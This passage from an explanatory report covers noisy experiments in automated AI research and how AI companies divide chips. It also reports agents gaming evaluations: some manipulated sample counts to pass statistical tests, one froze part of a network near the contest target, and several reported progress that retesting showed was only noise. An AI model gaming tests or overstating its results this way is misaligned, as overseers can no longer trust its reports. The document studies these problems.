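| 10 large runs | 0.9 | 1.7s | 81% | 1.39s |

The small runs produce the worst winner of the three, even though their measured gains make them look more than six times as productive as the large runs. A manager who rewards teams for their best reported result would therefore encourage them to run too many tests, each of them too small.

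The correction is larger when the average idea makes the model worse. Suppose the average idea makes it worse by s, and r is 0.6. An idea that appears to improve the model by s is 2s above average. Its expected true effect is −s + 0.6² × 2s = −0.28s, so the company should reject it.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 questions not used for choosing. With 16 questions for choosing, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other versions was real, depending on the model and task. Across question sets of different sizes, the formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of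 about 6 percentage points. The formula overestimated the share when a few of the rewrites were disastrous.

The overstatement persisted over whole searches. After 20 rounds with the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These experiments tested instructions, not training runs, but a small set of questions misleads in much the same way as a small number of runs.

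### METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Each model worked as an agent with 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on GPU time and its own inference over five days. Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents started from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds.

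METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and to confirm promising ones with eight. Afterwards, it retrained each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

The contest's maintainer then reviewed the two best models' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas usable. The usable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, so the usable gains were only about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked a faster data loader from GPT-5.5 and a shorter training schedule from Opus 4.8, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

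One of the rejected changes froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the contest's target. This saves time in the contest but is unlikely to help with any other model. More confirmation runs can rule out luck, but they don't expose this kind of problem, so someone still has to check whether the result is useful elsewhere.

Retesting took little compute in this case. One run uses about 0.19 GPU-hours, so 40 runs use about 7.6 GPU-hours and cost $11 to $23 at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Repeating one of Hugging Face's 288-GPU-hour tests 40 times would cost $17,000 to $35,000 at the same rates.

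METR ran each model only once from this record, which was already highly optimized, and thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models, but they show that an agent can spend thousands of dollars on experiments and report progress that is only noise.

### Fixing the evaluation in AIRA2

Noise does more damage when each researcher also chooses how to measure success. In earlier systems like AIRA2, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. A lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor solution look good, and later agents would build on it. One such bug produced a perfect score and ruined the rest of the search.

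Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced this with a fixed, hidden evaluation. They split the labeled data once and gave the agents 80% for training. A separate program used another 10% to score solutions during the search and the last 10% to choose the final one. The agents saw their scores but not the answers.

According to the paper, the fixed evaluation raised the average percentile rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. (The averages in its results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7.) The gain is similar to that from using four workers instead of one. Without the fixed evaluation, performance did not improve after the first 24 hours, despite another 48 hours on eight GPUs.

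Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame this kind of decline on noisy evaluation. Others had blamed overfitting, in which a system in effect memorizes the data used to score it. Hambardzumyan's team points out that solutions chosen on the search data did almost as well on the final test as solutions chosen on data that the search had never used. If the agents had been memorizing the search data, the solutions chosen on it should have got worse as the search went on, but they kept improving.

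This is good evidence against memorization over 72 hours, though longer searches may still overfit. It doesn't show which part of the new evaluation helped most, because the researchers fixed the data split, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents at once. The main drawback was that agents had 20% less training data.

### Lucky seeds and lucky agents

Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, ran a larger test in August 2026. Its report, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by agents based on 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe needs 2,600.

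To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe had only about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck, which implies that a single run's loss typically varies by about 0.0013. The contest on which the test was based also requires results to clear a noise threshold, which Prime Intellect explains is to prevent "seed hacking", or trying seeds until one happens to work. In earlier experiments, some agents manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

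The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 runs, they also discovered that results with the same seed differ much less than results with different seeds. By comparing the old and new recipes on the same seed, they could detect smaller improvements without using more compute. Weaker models often rejected an idea after testing it on one seed or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it.

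Results also varied by chance between agent runs. Two runs with the same model and software differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. If results are roughly normal, a gap of 54 steps implies a standard deviation of about 48, and the best run would be about 40 steps better than a typical one out of three, or about 60 steps better out of six.

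The winning recipes are still real improvements, because they passed the eight-seed test. But a company that starts the same agent once should expect a worse result than the best run. Small differences between models could also easily be due to luck, such as the one after 24 hours between GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3,160 steps, and Opus 4.8, at 3,180. Claude Fable 5, at 3,010, was clearly ahead of both.

### What the remedies cost

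A confirmation run is a new run that was not used to select the result it checks. Only promising results need one, so confirmation can take far less compute than making every test larger. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that first measures how much results vary between random seeds. The system then tests each idea with one seed and reruns only the few best ideas with new seeds.

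*AutoScientists* uses even fewer extra runs. If a change beats the current best by more than twice the noise, the system accepts it immediately. If the gain is smaller, the change needs a second run that also beats the current best. But if the current best has been run only once, a useless change has about a one-in-three chance of passing, because an unlucky score in that single run is easier for both of the new version's runs to beat. Rerunning the current best too would make the check stricter.

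Repeating every test with more seeds takes much more compute, since halving the error requires four times as many runs. The strongest agents in Prime Intellect's test used three seeds for borderline results and eight only when a record seemed likely. Testing 100 ideas with eight seeds each would take 800 runs. Running one seed for every idea, two more for the best 20 and another five for the best four would take 160.

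Running more seeds doesn't reduce uncertainty that comes from the code. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write several programs for the same idea, then chose the best idea and program. They compared the chosen program with new programs written from the same description. In two experiments on small data-classification tasks, the chosen programs improved accuracy by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points, but the new ones by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for most of the difference.

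A company that only wants to reuse the winning program can keep the larger gain, but one that wants to apply the idea to a different model should expect something closer to the smaller gain. Ning and colleagues calculate that, for judging an idea, a new program is more informative than a second seed unless writing and setting up the program takes about 10 to 13 times as many resources as running a seed. Extra researchers can therefore be useful by independently writing new versions of promising ideas.

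Shrinking the estimates needs no extra runs. The company subtracts the variance of the noise from the variance of its results, which gives an estimate of s² and therefore of r². It then multiplies each idea's lead over the average by r². In one of Hu and Tang's checks with 16 questions, this reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to within 0.6, though estimates from a single search were imprecise. When all ideas have had equally noisy tests, shrinking doesn't change which one comes first, but it helps the company decide whether the winner is worth adopting or testing at a larger scale.

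A small audit can also correct the overall improvement reported for a search. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, which added about a tenth to the evaluation compute of a search with 16 questions. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

A common record of all tests, including failures, also takes almost no chip time. Suppose that four researchers each run a quarter-size test of the same idea without knowing about the others. The chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is 9.6% if the idea is useless and 74% if it is good. If they combined their results into a single test, the chance of a positive result would be 2.5% for a useless idea and 80% for a good one. Nobody can combine the results this way if the researchers report only successes.

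The company can also control errors across the whole stream of tests. The strictest method divides the allowed risk among the tests. To keep the chance of even one false discovery in 1,000 tests below 2.5%, the company has to use a threshold of 0.0025% for each test. Power then falls from 80% to about 10%, and restoring it takes three times as much compute per test.

Controlling the false share is more practical. In the first plan, lowering the threshold from 2.5% to 0.8% would cut the false share from 22% to 10%, but true finds would also fall from 80 to about 65 unless the company made each test about 35% larger. Since researchers don't know how many tests are still to come, some methods start with an allowance for errors, use part of it on each test and add to it after each discovery. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) draws on this work for agents that reuse their benchmarks.

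These guarantees hold only if every test is counted. They can also fail if agents pick the best of several candidates before testing, or keep reusing the same evaluation questions. Hu and Tang note that both practices invalidate the error rates of two tests they tried.

### Whether a later stage makes false leads cheap

A company may not need to worry about false leads if a later stage catches them. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare automated research to fuzz testing, which looks for software bugs by trying huge numbers of inputs. They recommend guiding the search with frequent, imperfect signals and using a separate, protected test to determine what counts as a discovery.

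The earlier example shows when this works. Suppose that the total budget equals 1,000 full-size tests and must also cover one confirmation for every positive result. Each confirmation has 80% power and the same 2.5% threshold. The number of good ideas that pass both stages is then:

| Compute per confirmation | Full-size tests | Quarter-size tests | Sixteenth-size tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a full-size test | 58 | 76 | 87 |
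| 10 times as much | 32 | 30 | 21 |
| 100 times as much | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If confirming an idea takes no more compute than a full-size test, small tests are clearly better, and confirmation removes nearly all the false discoveries. Quarter-size tests lose their advantage once confirmation takes about eight times as much compute as a full-size test. So false discoveries matter little for a model like NanoGPT, which trains in under two minutes, but they can waste a lot of compute if only a near-frontier run can confirm an idea.

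People may also run out of time to check results. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that if agents can produce results with little effort, there could be too many to verify. The paper mainly covers biology and other empirical sciences, but METR also needed a human expert to distinguish useful speedups from tricks. Ten thousand automated researchers could produce far more candidates than a few such experts could review.

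A later stage can't recover the good ideas that the first stage rejected. In the plan with 4,000 tests, 285 of the 400 good ideas fail. The company still finds more good ideas than it would with 1,000 tests, but if researchers treat those 285 failures as proof that the ideas don't work, they may never try them again.

In a loop that builds on every accepted change, a false lead becomes the starting point for later experiments before a final check can catch it. Hu and Tang tried confirming each change immediately, but found no benefit within the same evaluation budget. They used half the questions to choose a change and the other half to confirm it. Averaged over 32 pairs of searches, final accuracy was 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2) than when they kept the best-scoring change without confirming it. Splitting the questions left fewer for choosing, and even without confirmation, a lucky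 score for the current version made it harder for later false leads to pass. Confirming with new data might have worked better, but it would have needed extra compute.

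## How AI companies divide chips among research teams

An AI company's research teams compete for chips with one another, with final training runs and with paying customers. Executives decide how many chips go to research and how many to products. Managers divide the research share among projects, and a scheduling program determines which job runs next when a GPU becomes free.

### How much compute goes to research

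Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

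It then estimated the final training runs separately. The largest run produced GPT-4.5 and probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Using middle values, that is about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million. It put the total for all released models at about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute.

The ranges for GPT-4.5 run from $130 million to $1.2 billion, and even the high end is less than a quarter of $5 billion. The two-year assumption matters less. Final runs would account for 12% of R&D compute if the period were one year and 8% if it were three.

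The other 90% includes experiments, synthetic data generation, and training runs for models that OpenAI never released. Even if experiments made up only half of it, they would still have used more than four times as much compute as the final runs.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about three months later.

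| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs, as a share of R&D compute | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of all compute | unknown | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | unknown | less than a third |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | not included |
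| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | not included |

MiniMax's 22.6% share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because it excludes their final runs and still counts their experiments.

A company behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for them. MiniMax devotes a larger share of its spending to final runs than OpenAI does, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that, even with copying, both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

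The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI, which infers the even split from reported spending. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a news report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. The same report gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost roughly the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, which Downing (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, more than its compute bill for the first half of the year.

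Google DeepMind's chip use is harder to estimate than OpenAI's because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power). Its range for OpenAI is narrower, 1.25 million to 2.19 million, because OpenAI disclosed that its chips drew 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, which gives a middle estimate of 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

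### Who decides at OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that the top executives, Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, divided the company's chips between research and products. He said the heads of research divided the research share among projects, and a small team moved GPUs to new work as old projects ended. Brockman has called allocating GPUs "pain and suffering" (Goldman, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, 2026). Simo left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), so his account of who decides is partly out of date.

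In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to that amount.

The team instead received a much smaller amount from the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely turned this team down. OpenAI disbanded the roughly 25-person team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman wrote on X that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work as its models became more consequential.

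One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The amount also depended on the date at which OpenAI's compute was counted. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the first figure is only 1.2% of the second, although the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it was not yet using.

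A company can also move chips between projects within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop.

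These percentages imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the GPUs in this kind of work before the restriction and about a tenth a week later. The total fell by only about 2%. Researchers apparently had other experiments ready and lacked only the chips to run them, though the figures don't show whether those experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

Safety monitoring also uses chips. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to every experiment, the same chips could run about a sixth fewer experiments.

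### From a market to a hierarchy at Google

Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs until 2023, gave each researcher credits to buy chip time, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Two former employees, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system in a May 2026 Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives reprinted.

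In a market like this, researchers can spend more credits on an urgent run or save credits by waiting for a quiet time. But the market doesn't add chips, so if Google had doubled the number of researchers and given each the same credits as before, the price would have roughly doubled and each researcher could have bought about half as much.

In 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, where managers had more control over research. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says it is tight whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips now often propose short projects that might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

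Google replied that it has a rigorous process for giving chips to the most important priorities and that it balances current customers' needs against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that Google makes sure DeepMind can build leading models but is short of compute in the near term.

Many of the people who described these problems had left Google to start companies, so they aren't a representative sample, though they may be right. Dai left because he didn't expect to get enough chips to improve how models understand images. Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024, after concluding that Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training. He believed the next major advances would come from reinforcement learning.

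Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of training, but that doesn't prove that Google divided its chips badly. To judge the decision, we would have to know what extra experiments on reinforcement learning would have found in 2024 and what Google would have lost by stopping other work to run them, and records of who got the chips don't show either.

Managers don't always allocate chips based on what they think of the experiments. DeepMind offered Goldie more compute when she was planning to leave, but she left anyway. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that some researchers at leading labs work on language models partly because they would otherwise get no chips. If researchers choose projects that are likely to get chips, managers may see few other proposals and conclude that they are funding the best ideas available.

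Nvidia's own researchers can't get all the chips they want, even though the company designs them. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep-learning research, told Goldman that one of his main jobs is to find more compute for his teams. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sometimes tells him the chips he wants have already been sold. The Nemotron language models that Catanzaro's teams build began to get more support once colleagues saw them as important to Nvidia's future.

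### How a scheduler shares a cluster

Once a team has its share, its researchers submit jobs to a scheduler. Suppose that two teams share 1,024 GPUs.

The company first sets a quota, for example 512 GPUs for each of two teams. A strict quota leaves chips idle when one team has little to run, so schedulers can let the other team borrow them. If the first team is using only 300 GPUs, the second can use 724.

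Jobs also have a priority class. A run that is holding up a product launch might have high priority, ordinary experiments normal priority, and speculative ones low priority. Within a class, the scheduler may favor jobs that have waited longer or teams that have recently used less than their quota.

When the first team wants its 212 unused GPUs back, the scheduler can preempt some of the second team's jobs, which means stopping them and putting them back in the queue. A job that saves its state every hour can later continue from the last save and loses at most an hour of work, but a job that saves nothing has to start again.

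Large runs are harder to place because they need many closely connected GPUs at once. Suppose a run needs a particular block of 512 GPUs, each at a random point in a one-day job. If the scheduler lets those jobs finish and starts nothing new, the last GPU comes free after nearly 24 hours. The GPUs sit idle for 12 hours on average, which wastes 256 GPU-days.

The scheduler could preempt the 512 jobs instead. That would also waste about 256 GPU-days if the jobs have to restart from the beginning, but only about 11 if they save their state every hour.

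The scheduler can also fill the gaps with small jobs, which is called backfilling. If a GPU comes free 18 hours before the large run starts, the scheduler can use it for any job that will finish by then. Researchers must state a time limit for each job, and the scheduler stops any job that exceeds it. The 256 idle GPU-days are enough for nearly 74,000 of Karpathy's five-minute runs.

A company that often does large runs can permanently reserve a block of GPUs for them. These runs then start quickly, but everyone else has fewer GPUs, and the block may be idle between runs unless the company lets preemptible jobs use it.

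### One large run or 5,120 small ones

A run that uses 512 GPUs for ten days takes 5,120 GPU-days, so it displaces 5,120 runs that each need one GPU for one day. The effect on other researchers can last much longer than ten days.

Suppose researchers submit 900 one-day runs a day to the cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Normally it has room for all of them. During the large run it can complete only 512 a day, so the queue grows by 388 a day and reaches 3,880 after 10 days. When the large run ends, the cluster has only 124 GPUs more than it needs for each day's new runs, so clearing the queue takes about 31 days.

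If researchers submitted 700 runs a day, the queue would reach only 1,880 runs and clear in about six days. Going from 700 to 900 runs a day increases the work by 29% but makes the recovery five times as long. So extra researchers can cause long delays even when the cluster has enough chips for all their runs on an average day.

### Why full clusters have long queues

Even without large runs, jobs arrive irregularly and vary in length. A cluster with spare chips can handle a busy morning, but a nearly full one still has jobs waiting when the next busy period begins.

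Queueing theory gives a simple formula for a block of chips that runs one job at a time. If jobs arrive at random, their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few long ones), and the block is busy a fraction u of the time, then

average wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

A similar but longer formula covers 100 GPUs that each run a separate job. With jobs that last one day on average, the waits are:

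| Share of time the chips are busy | Average wait for a single block | Average wait for any one of 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 days | less than 2 minutes |
| 90% | 9 days | about half an hour |
| 95% | 19 days | about 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 99 days | about 21 hours |

Small jobs wait much less because one of the 100 GPUs comes free about every 15 minutes, while a job that needs the whole block must wait for all of it to come free. In both columns, waits grow sharply as the chips approach full use.

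Idle chips are expensive, so a company has good reason to keep them busy. But when tests wait in a queue, their results arrive later and delay the next decision. Ten thousand researchers need about ten rounds of shared results to search a list of ideas efficiently. A half-hour wait for the small tests in each round adds about five hours in total, while a 21-hour wait adds almost nine days.

Priority classes shorten the wait for urgent jobs by lengthening it for others. Putting short jobs first reduces the average wait, since ten one-hour jobs delay a ten-day job by only ten hours, while running the ten-day job first would delay each of them by ten days. But a researcher who needs large runs may then wait a very long time unless the company also reserves chips for them.

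### What cluster records show

Two sets of records from research clusters show which jobs used the chips. Both date from before researchers used AI agents on today's scale.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters with about 24,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. More than 90% of the jobs needed no more than one eight-GPU server, but together they used less than a tenth of the GPU time. Meta's scheduler could preempt a job only after it had run for two hours, and no job could run for more than seven days at a stretch, so a longer run would have had to save its state and restart.

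The contrast was even greater at Acme, a data center of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024) published six months of its 2023 records in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. In one of Acme's two clusters, jobs that tested finished or partly trained models made up 92.9% of all jobs and used 0.8% of the GPU time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of the time. In the other cluster, pretraining made up 0.9% of jobs and used 69.5% of the time.

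Most jobs are small, but large jobs use most of the GPU-hours. In the first Acme cluster, evaluation jobs used only about 0.8% of GPU time, yet they waited longest because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining. A small job starts quickly only if the scheduler lets it use the free chips.

These records can't confirm Epoch's estimate that experiments use more compute than final runs, because pretraining jobs include both experiments and the runs that produce released models. Even a large run may be an experiment. Both organizations may also have done some of their work on other clusters.

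### When agents submit the jobs

Agents need chips to run on as well as chips for experiments. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, $600 would rent 200 to 400 GPU-hours, about as much as one of Hugging Face's tests used. The agents probably use fewer GPU-hours than this, since OpenAI's prices include a profit margin.

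This spending has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's total compute spending triples in a year. If the monthly doubling continued for a year, it would multiply this spending by 4,096, so OpenAI will have to limit its agents' use of chips if the growth doesn't slow by itself.

Some limits on AI use already exist. Catanzaro said that his team at Nvidia uses AI heavily and that its main complaint is wanting "higher limits", though he didn't explain how the limits work. Meta's employees have competed to use the most AI. One of them built a dashboard that ranked coworkers by the number of AI tokens they used, according to Goldman's newsletter.

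Companies also have to decide whose quota an agent's experiments count against. Suppose ten researchers share 1,000 GPUs equally, so each gets 100. If one of them starts 90 agents and the scheduler treats every agent as a separate user, there are now 100 users with ten GPUs each. That researcher controls 910 GPUs, while each colleague has ten. The others could respond by starting their own agents, which would restore equal shares but use more of the company's compute for agents' thinking. If the scheduler instead counts all the agents against their owner's 100 GPUs, starting more agents doesn't get the researcher more GPUs, so the researcher has a reason to stop when another agent no longer improves the choice of experiments.

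## What company records and researchers say about labor and compute

People have tried to estimate how much faster a company's research would go with more labor and the same chips. Records of who gets the chips don't show this, so the estimates rely on how quickly the company's models improve, how much code its staff write and what its researchers report. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, where labor and compute have both grown quickly, so much of the dispute is about how to separate their effects.

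### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at an AI company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

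METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

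Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The acceleration therefore seems to come mostly from people working faster with AI, and is weaker evidence about what thousands of independent automated researchers would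 add.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this forecast is for a company whose compute is growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. A company that expects several times as many chips next year may see no shortage of experiment compute, even if its researchers would soon run short if the number of chips were fixed.

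Outsiders can't check the details because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

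### Greenblatt's formula

To separate labor from compute, several people have used a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two people behind the SlowCorp thought experiment:

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute here means the compute used to test ideas, and both inputs equal 1 at the starting level. The formula is a version of the economists' production function with no ceiling on the pace. Its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace.

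| Labor | Research compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | unchanged | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | doubled | 4.8 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | unchanged | 12.6 times |

With ten times the labor and the same compute, another unit of labor adds 35% of what it would have added at the start. Doubling the compute raises that to 48%.

The exponents are a rough estimate. Kwa, a METR researcher who uses the formula, says only that Greenblatt argues they could be about right (Kwa 2026). Cotra's simpler version gives labor and compute equal exponents of 0.5. The exponents can be checked against what companies spend. Greenblatt's numbers imply that a company trying to get the most progress for its money would spend $1.22 on research labor for every dollar on research compute. If AI companies spend less on labor than on research compute, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, labor's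 exponent should be below 0.5. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the labor would only double the pace.

Labor in this formula also refers to how fast employees work rather than how many there are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the post to which others trace the formula, discusses "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration is as useful as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Having four times as many employees would help less because of crowding. With the crowding exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 from the SlowCorp comparison, having ten times as many researchers is equivalent to the original workforce working two to five times as fast. If research compute stays the same, the pace then rises to 1.5 to 2.4 times its old level, well below the 3.5 in the table.

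### How much of the acceleration extra compute explains

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula to dispute METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up progress by using more compute to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that AI gives companies a strong reason to do so, because more productive researchers have more ideas worth testing.

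In the formula, the value of one more unit of compute depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, an extra unit of compute is worth more than before until the company has K times as much compute. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should therefore multiply its compute by K. The pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that increase comes from labor and 45% from compute. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same way gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for everything else.

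The main weakness is the assumption about price, since extra chips for experiments may have to come from training runs or paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli considers this case. AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling, which the formula confirms. If costs rose that steeply, a company whose researchers became ten times as productive would only double its research compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic adjusted so little in a year, because dividing compute well is a main concern for a leading AI company.

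Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's spending supports only part of the argument. Anthropic's research and development compute probably cost more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But research compute must have grown faster than before to explain an acceleration. Total spending was already rising quickly, and if research compute kept growing at its old rate, it would help explain the old pace of progress but not the doubling.

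METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in a sense AI caused the whole increase in pace. That is a reasonable way to measure AI's total effect on the company. But for a company that can't buy more chips, only the effect of the labor matters. If the pace doubled and Tadepalli's shares are right, AI would have raised the pace to only about 1.4 times its old level without the extra research compute. If labor accounts for the full 80%, that figure would be about 1.7 times.

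The dispute also matters for regulation. Tadepalli thinks a larger role for compute strengthens the case for rules that limit research compute. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The doubling counts only if it is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Whether the threshold is met could therefore depend on whether extra compute that AI made worthwhile is counted as an effect of automation or as growth in inputs.

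Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. If those reports separated experiments from other uses and covered several years, they could show whether research compute accelerated along with progress.

### How much faster the researchers must be

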